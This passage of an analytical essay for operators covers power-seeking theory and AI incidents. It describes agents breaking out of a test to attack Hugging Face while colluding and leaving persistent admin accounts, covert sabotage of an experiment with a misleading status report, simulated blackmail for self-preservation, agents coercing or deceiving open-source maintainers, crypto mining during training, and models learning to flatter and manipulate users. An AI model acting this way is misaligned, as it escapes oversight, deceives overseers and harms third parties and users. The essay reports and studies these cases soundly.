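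All this assumes that the agent weighs advantages and disadvantages. A language model might instead follow habits it picked up in training, or imitate a careful office worker. An operator can't determine which of these a model does by reasoning about goals in general.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalise the argument mathematically. Their model, a Markov decision process, has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states (sometimes with an element of chance), and a reward for being in each state. They asked which actions are best under most of the possible ways to assign rewards to states.

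Suppose the toner agent has just placed an order. It can hand back its supplier log-in, which leads to a single end state. Or it can keep the log-in and then choose among three end states: ordering more, returning the goods or leaving the account idle. Draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four require the log-in, so:

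P(keeping the log-in is best) = 3/4

The fraction is the same without any random draw. Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to a state that requires the log-in.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is best under at least as many reshufflings of the rewards as the second. Their main theorem applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. They model switching a system off as an end state that leads nowhere else, and the theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid that state when many other long-run outcomes are available.

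They define an agent's power in a state as the best score it could achieve from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. If the toner agent's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its power is 1/2 once it has handed back the log-in. With the log-in, it can pick the best of three end states, which raises its power to 3/4. Keeping the log-in is therefore power-seeking in their sense, even if the agent only fails to log out.

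The theorem is about how many reward functions favour seeking power, but operators don't choose theirs at random. If the operator gives the highest reward for placing the order and handing back the log-in, an optimal agent will hand it back every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. They also note that their results cover only optimal policies in finite models, whereas policies learned for complex tasks are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise anyway, but don't claim to know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others.

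Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. As Clark recounts, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to a broader class of decision-makers, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent which learns any goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid being shut down in a new situation. Both papers offer mathematical arguments about tendencies across many possible goals rather than experiments, so neither predicts what a particular product will do.

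### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to make that much, because it would take time and they might fail. An agent whose only goal is to fetch milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources on the way, because that would delay the milk.

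We can see how much costs matter by adding one to the toner example. Let the rewards again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let keeping the log-in cost the agent an amount *c* between 0 and 1. The chance that keeping it is still best is:

3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

The chance is 50% at a cost of 0.25 and 27% at 0.5. The main theorem avoids this problem because it averages over an unlimited future, which makes a one-off cost disappear, but many business tasks end within hours.

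Gallow also calculates how an ideally rational agent would behave if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as random. On this calculation, the odds that such an agent would choose to acquire resources or protect its own survival are no better than even. But it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, and give it more choices later. Turner and colleagues proved something close to the bias towards more choices, so they and Gallow disagree less about the mathematics than about whether having more choices amounts to power. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the bias towards unchanged desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an operator who rewrites an agent's instructions has one less reason to expect resistance.

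Clark replies to Gallow that we don't need to assume random desires when a goal takes time to achieve. If an agent has to keep running to reach its goal, anyone who might stop it early lowers its chances, whatever the goal is. But Clark concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) similarly concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals is at least partly true but may not predict much. This is because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it. For example, the toner agent might have to choose between a larger budget and a manager's log-in, and which gives it more power depends on what it is trying to do.

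Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument treats three different claims as one: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An artificial agent could hold back for similar reasons. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises five challenges to the theorems themselves.

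This is a strong objection to the argument for catastrophe, which is Thorstad's target, but an operator has smaller things to worry about. An agent that runs up 5,000 euros of unauthorised credit, or keeps a manager's password, would already be a serious problem for a business. To expect such behaviour, we need only suppose that agents sometimes pursue what would help them and that their internal restraints sometimes fail.

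Thorstad also argues that language models understand people's values too well to follow a badly worded goal at any cost. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But as Dragan's booking example suggested, such an answer is weak evidence of what a model will do when it gets stuck partway through a long task.

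### Cryptocurrency mining during training

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, a model that writes code and uses software tools, when the agent tried to acquire something very like money. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the team's own training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by performing huge numbers of calculations.

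The team first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring across training runs, at times when the agent was running code. The team then found from the logs that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted some of the team's graphics processors from training to mining, which raised the team's costs, and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither action was in the task instructions or necessary for the tasks.

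The researchers call these events "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. "Side effects" seems accurate, but "instrumental" is harder to support. Cryptocurrency would not have helped ROME with its programming tasks, and the researchers describe no sign that it had a use for any. Other explanations fit at least as well. An agent tries many actions during training, and ROME may have reproduced mining commands from text it had learned from. It might also have run somebody else's mining software, hidden in a code package it was working with. That can be hard to rule out, because a log that shows an agent starting a program doesn't always show what the program was for. The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* implies more purpose than this evidence supports.

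The ROME case still shows that an agent's diversion of computing power can be expensive and hard to detect. The team learned of the mining from a firewall, while its measures of training progress had shown no problem. A business that judged an agent only by how well it did its job could miss a similar diversion until it received the computing bill.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Unlike ROME, OpenAI's agents acquired access they had a use for. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string of characters, known as a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with their usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident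 that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. At least some of these were probably impossible.

Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to score and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

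The agents reached the internet and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained some credentials and internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they had administrator control of the software store by late June and of a wider computing cluster by 19 July.

The agents' attack on another company served the assigned task only in that they were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions, whereas METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. They already knew how to produce the flags, but they attacked because they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

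This matches the instrumental-goal argument well. The agents worked over several days, access was useful to them, they had the means to get it, and no drawback they considered outweighed the benefit. Some of the access outlasted the agents that had gained it. In June, one agent created a permanent user account in the software store. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, built on a different model, regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left behind. An operator who stops a misbehaving agent therefore also has to find whatever it has stored, or the next agent may use it.

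A learned habit of cheating could explain much of this as well. OpenAI found that an agent in training had broken into where a hidden reference program was stored, copied the program into its answer and received a reward. Attempts to get around the test environment's limits became more common as training went on. Rogero points out that OpenAI's models had been exploiting the software store for over two months. OpenAI kept training them during this period, which reinforced the behaviour whenever it worked.

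If agents gathered access because it is useful for almost anything, they should do so even when their tasks are going well, whereas if they have learned to cheat when stuck, they should do so mainly on tasks they can't solve. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, which favours the second explanation. The first is still possible, because an agent that weighs benefits against drawbacks would also have little reason to seek extra access for an easy task.

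Neither explanation easily accounts for how much the agents helped one another. Some ran experiments for others to learn from, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chance of passing. Many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but an agent that pursued only its own score would still have had no reason to help. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, and this training may have led them to cooperate even with agents they were never supposed to meet.

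The agents often recognised that attacking real companies was outside their assignment. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems on ethical grounds, but kept using the access it had stolen. Thorstad may therefore be right that models understand the moral objections, but this did little to restrain these agents.

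OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. On-call staff traced it to the test but said there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the software store. Investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control, and OpenAI closed the gaps it found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents were exchanging messages again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The following day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be involved until 20 July, after another internal alert.

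OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the agents' motives both have weaknesses. OpenAI was investigating itself. METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report. The team also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. METR found that the model made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. The broad sequence of events is well established, because Hugging Face found matching evidence on its own systems, but explanations of why the agents acted as they did are less certain.

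Most businesses will never run tens of thousands of agents with their safeguards off. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into systems could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the result comes from the developer and concerns a single test. A business can still reproduce some of the conditions on a smaller scale by giving several agents an impossible task, plenty of time and shared file storage.

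### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

Leverage over people differs from money and access because its value depends on how somebody responds. In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which models from several developers, including its own, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In Bostrom's terms, the models used leverage as a means of self-preservation. The researchers found this behaviour because they had built the scenarios to look for it and read the transcripts. No real person was threatened. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might also turn to blackmail because the scenario reads like a story that leads to it.

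*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in eliminating its models' misconduct in the original blackmail tests, but it also describes newer failures. In one scenario, a model is the main research agent on a project at a fictional AI laboratory. It has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent. The project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post on the subject. The experiment is due to start that night.

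In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it would have no effect, then reported that the experiment had completed successfully. The model did not disclose the change in response to a general request for a status report. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary had left out any changes.

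Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models never did, but many of them intervened openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, for example by putting the experiment on hold and telling the team.

None of these models gained money or new access. They used permissions they already had to override a decision by the people in charge, apparently out of concern for the welfare of AI models. This defeated their assigned task. The study gives little evidence that agents accumulate resources, but it shows that an agent can act against its operator without acquiring anything. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment from investors. In some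 runs it helped with the cover-up, and in at least one it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Many people would approve of the warning, but a business would still want to know that its software might do this.

Awareness of being tested may also explain this behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These results do not clearly show that suspicion caused the sabotage, but there are too few runs to rule it out. Lynch and colleagues also searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were testing. The rates are therefore poor estimates of how often such failures would happen in a real company, and a model with a low rate may have faced a scenario poorly suited to eliciting failures from it.

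### Has it happened in commercial use?

ROME was in training, OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the blackmail and sabotage took place in fictional companies. Claude Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supplies was for a simulated vending business. The closest cases from real use are smaller and harder to interpret.

Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which an agent sought leverage over a real person. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. It proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into reversing the decision, which served its task of getting the code accepted. The incident came to light because the attack was public. The agent's owner may have given it instructions that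 encouraged a combative style, so the case doesn't establish that an agent would turn to coercion without prompting.

Axios also mentions that an OpenClaw agent owned by Dan Botero, head of engineering at an AI company, decided without prompting to look for a job. A job is a source of money, but the anecdote is only one sentence long, so we can't tell whether the agent had any use for the money or was imitating what people do.

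The PocketOS deletion is the closest of these cases to the purchasing agent, because it happened in a working business and involved a borrowed credential. OpenAI's agents behaved similarly on a larger scale. But nothing in Crane's account suggests that the PocketOS agent was trying to keep the access or use it for anything else. Its behaviour looks more like taking whatever will get it past an obstacle than building up resources for the future.

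An operator can check its own records for accounts, stored passwords or running programs left behind by an agent that was gathering access for later. An agent that borrows a credential only to get past an obstacle has no further use for it once the job is done. When OpenAI cleaned up after its agents in July, it removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. An agent in an ordinary company might save a log-in for an innocent reason, such as to avoid asking for it twice, but the next agent to find it will have the same access.

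## How can an optimiser gain influence over its users?

A feed ranker selects much of what its users read and watch, though it can't threaten them as models have done in simulated blackmail cases. Its influence over what people see can do harm in two ways. If clicks are a poor guide to what people value, a system that maximises clicks will serve its users badly, even if they never change. The system could also raise its score by turning its users into people who click more.

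Bad service is easier for an operator to detect than a change the system has made to users' tastes. Asking users whether they are satisfied can reveal bad service, but users whose tastes the system has changed may truthfully say that they are.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed the goal of the company's product managers from showing people relevant content to getting friends and relatives to interact more with one another. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the results, drawing on internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. According to the documents, the company also had a commercial motive, as comments, likes and reshares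 had declined throughout 2017 and it feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Multipliers adjusted these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a family photo with 60 likes scored the same as a post that drew two significant comments, both angry.

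The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests that August, people spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it attracted comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change to Facebook's ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Neither account is impartial, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic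 and the party was estimating its own behaviour, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion. The metric failed partly because an insult can produce as many comments as a good conversation, and it became less reliable as the people writing posts learned what scored well.

Facebook staff proposed several fixes. One was to reduce the ranker's boost for posts that it predicted would attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that doing this for civic and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version, but according to an internal memo the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interactions metric, the faulty proxy that the fix was meant to correct.

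Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew the "angry" emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. When the company finally set the emoji's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Facebook could also halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but this safeguard failed for a few posts with scores as high as a billion, which stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut.

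In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. A company spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, noting that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to the broadest accusation, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that the metric favoured posts many users thought worse.

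### What Twitter users said they wanted

Facebook's documents report its staff's conclusions, but outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter, now called X, without the company's help. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the site's ranker had selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

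The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers for chronological tweets varied.

| Participants' answers | Difference in ranked tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
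| Reader's feelings towards the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, engagement rose while users rated the tweets they saw lower. Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the ranker's choices, so engagement was a mediocre but not useless proxy for what they wanted.

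Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranker that followed users' answers. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was happier and less angry than Twitter's. It also contained less political hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the opposing side. The share of tweets attacking that side stayed about the same. A platform that gives people more of what they ask for could therefore show them less from those who disagree with them. A real platform might produce a different result, because it could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find some civil ones from the other side.

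The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The audit also captured a single moment, so it can't establish how months of ranked tweets affect a person.

### Raising clicks by changing the user

A system might gain from changing its users. Suppose, for example, that a video app can show either of two items. Item A averages 0.5 clicks each time it is shown. Item B averages 0.3 clicks the first time, but seeing it changes the user's taste, and it averages 0.9 from then on.

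| Rounds counted | Clicks from A every time | Clicks from B every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.4 |

A one-step optimiser, which maximises clicks on the next item only, picks A. A ten-step optimiser picks B, because B yields 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4 expected clicks, against 10 × 0.5 = 5 for A. B is already ahead after two rounds. If the app runs indefinitely and discounts each later round by a factor δ, as Calvano's pricing algorithms did, B is the better choice whenever δ is above one third. The software can change people's tastes without being programmed to do so, because taste affects future clicks.

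Restricting the app to one step helps less than it might seem. If the app ever shows B, perhaps as an experiment, the user's taste changes, and B becomes the best choice for the next click as well.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an operator can also bring back the long-term incentive by accident. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A news recommender might change what its readers are interested in, or who its readers are. For example, inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away and leave an audience whose clicks are easier to predict. The recommender's accuracy then rises even though it has not got better at predicting any individual.

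Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the learning method does not respond to it, and built a simple game to test when it stays hidden. On each turn, a program either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point to the current turn's reward but takes a full point off the next one. A program trained only on the current turn should defect, and under ordinary training the programs nearly always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a technique called population-based training. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each one's training still counted only the current turn. Selection between programs had favoured those whose earlier choices raised their later rewards.

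Many companies do something similar when they test several versions of a product and keep the one with the best results. Suppose the video app has two rankers that both aim only for the next click. One always shows A, while the other has come to show B because of a quirk in its data. An analyst who compares them after ten rounds will keep the second, which has 8.4 clicks to the first's 5. The company would have unintentionally selected for changing its users' tastes.

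In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made click predictions improve faster, but also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. They had designed the simulation so that recommendations would change readers, so the result isn't evidence of how easily real people change, but it does show that a different training procedure can speed up the change even when the metric stays the same. They proposed repeatedly moving each program between separate copies of the environment so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

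Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of past choices to try to predict, before a new recommender goes live, how it would change users' preferences. To decide which changes to worry about, they considered comparing users' predicted preferences with their initial preferences, or with the preferences they would have developed if shown items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

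In their simulation, some preferences made users' choices easier to predict, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards those preferences. The researchers scored the choices each recommender led users to make against the preferences those users actually developed and against both standards.

| Recommender | Developed preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random items |
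|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three scores in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences users ended up with, which are the only ones that engagement records capture. Its choices had almost no value when judged by the preferences users started with. Adding the other two scores to its objective largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by about 30%, which many businesses would be reluctant to accept. The one-step recommender also shifted preferences, though less. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from shifting preferences, and they warn that this won't be true of every real service.

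### When is it manipulation and when is it learning?

In the video app, 0.3 clicks followed by 0.9 could result from a change that benefits the user or one that harms them. Item B could be films in Portuguese, which are difficult at first but enjoyable once the viewer has learned some of the language. It could also be alarming rumours about crime, which most people ignore until they have become frightened.

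Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse a similar example mathematically. A system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time, it will convert him whenever it has more than two rounds. The original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he came to believe it, but the converted Bob would always want to see it, so no single policy is best by both sets of preferences. A different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome.

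Judging a system by what the user wanted at the start would protect Bob, but it would also keep supplying conspiracy theories to a person who arrived believing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences, which might go on encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Judging by the user's final preferences can instead reward the system for changing them. An assistant asked to help a user eat better could satisfy her more easily by soothing her worries about her health, and she would end up content. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the system may do nothing at all.

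That result rules out a simple formula, but Carroll and colleagues note that people usually manage to help one another acceptably without one. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes of mind that come from good arguments or evidence. A practical test might be whether the influence would still work if the operator explained it to users beforehand. A film service could tell viewers that most people need to watch a few Portuguese films before they enjoy them, and lose little. If a news app told readers it was showing them crime rumours because frightened people click more, the effect would probably weaken. The test isn't perfect, since people sometimes knowingly take up habits they later regret, but it separates the two versions of item B.

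### Chat models trained on users' ratings

A chat model can influence people more precisely than a feed, because it can write a different reply for each user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer trains such a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users, with language models playing the users. The researchers collected ratings of the model's replies, trained it to produce more of what scored well, and repeated these steps until the ratings stopped improving.

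Williams and colleagues began with a version of Meta's small Llama 3 model that almost always behaved well because of its earlier safety training. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful tactics. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had gone through, much like Dragan's imaginary restaurant assistant. Other users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Lying about a booking exploits what a user can't see, but this advice changed what users did so that they would give better ratings later. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

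Their most worrying result came from conversations in which users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made only 2% of these users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward encouragement when they should not. The model learned to recognise them from background details about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training favoured this distinction because treating all users alike would have lowered the model's ratings from one group or the other.

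Such narrow targeting is hard to catch. When 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model trained with this share of susceptible users also scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

The obvious countermeasures only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed conventional safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but did improve the model's scores on safety tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking case, this stopped the lies, but the model began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

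No real person took part in the experiment, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often commercial chatbots manipulate people. But manipulation of this kind requires only that a few users are vulnerable to flattery and that the model can tell who they are. Feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply.

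A few months later, OpenAI had a problem with user ratings in a real product. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

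The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the chatbot's memory feature made the effect stronger. Some expert testers had said that the model's manner seemed off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because its usual evaluations and a small trial with users looked good. Several changes went in together, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It fits what Williams and colleagues had warned about, except that the flattery was so widespread that the public noticed within days, which probably would not have happened if only 2% of users had received it.

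Optimising for sales or votes can have a similar effect to optimising for ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and measured the side effects.

| What the model competed for | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
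| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

These problems appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. A company that tunes its advertising model on sales therefore can't rely on instructing it to be honest. The percentages are relative, so a rise of 188.6% nearly triples the amount of disinformation, but the total could still be small if there was very little to begin with.

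An agent can also pressure a particular person who stands between it and its goal. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could solve a hacking challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so, and AISI is unsure how far the agent believed the situation was fictional. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and most of them belonged to this one sustained effort, so the incident is evidence that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

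### How much do feeds change what people believe?

There is good evidence that feeds change people less than their critics suppose. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. People also choose much of what they see. As Milli and colleagues recount, studies found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas many commentators had earlier believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extremist videos step by step.

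Experiments that alter a feed more selectively have found some effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier version of the paper reports that people who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the opposing party than people whose feeds were unchanged.

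An optimiser's effects on its users can be very small. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a trial of several alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X. Together they lowered an index of political polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Time spent fell by less than half a minute a day on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X. The trial found no effect on users' well-being or their knowledge of the news.

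*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most informative recent study, and it helps explain why the Meta experiment found nothing. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid nearly 5,000 active X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. When these users switched to the ranked feed, they used X more and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards the other party did not change.

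Participants who switched the ranked feed off showed no comparable change in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The ranker promoted conservative activists, some users began to follow them, and the activists' posts kept appearing after those users switched to the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches a ranker off, as Meta's did, could therefore miss an effect that happened years earlier. This explanation also implies that the ranker influences which accounts people choose to follow.

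None of this establishes that a real ranker has gained engagement by changing people's minds. X's ranker raised engagement and moved opinions, but the change in opinions may have been a side effect of the posts it promoted and may not have changed how much people clicked. So far, the evidence that systems learn to change users because doing so improves their score comes from simulations. Field experiments can also miss some of a ranker's influence. They change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else keeps posting as before, so they can't capture the kind of shift the Polish party described, in which the metric changes what people write for everybody.

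For an operator, the fact that switching the ranker off had no effect may matter more than the size of the original shift. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling their users, which helps people who choose it early. If someone has already used the ranked feed for years, most of its influence on them may remain after they switch it off.

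## When has an operator lost control?

Operator control combines four abilities: to see what a system is doing in time to act, to correct its behaviour lastingly while it keeps running, to stop it without unacceptable losses, and to undo its effects by restoring whatever it changed. Switching off a feed ranker, for example, stops it but does not undo its influence on users.

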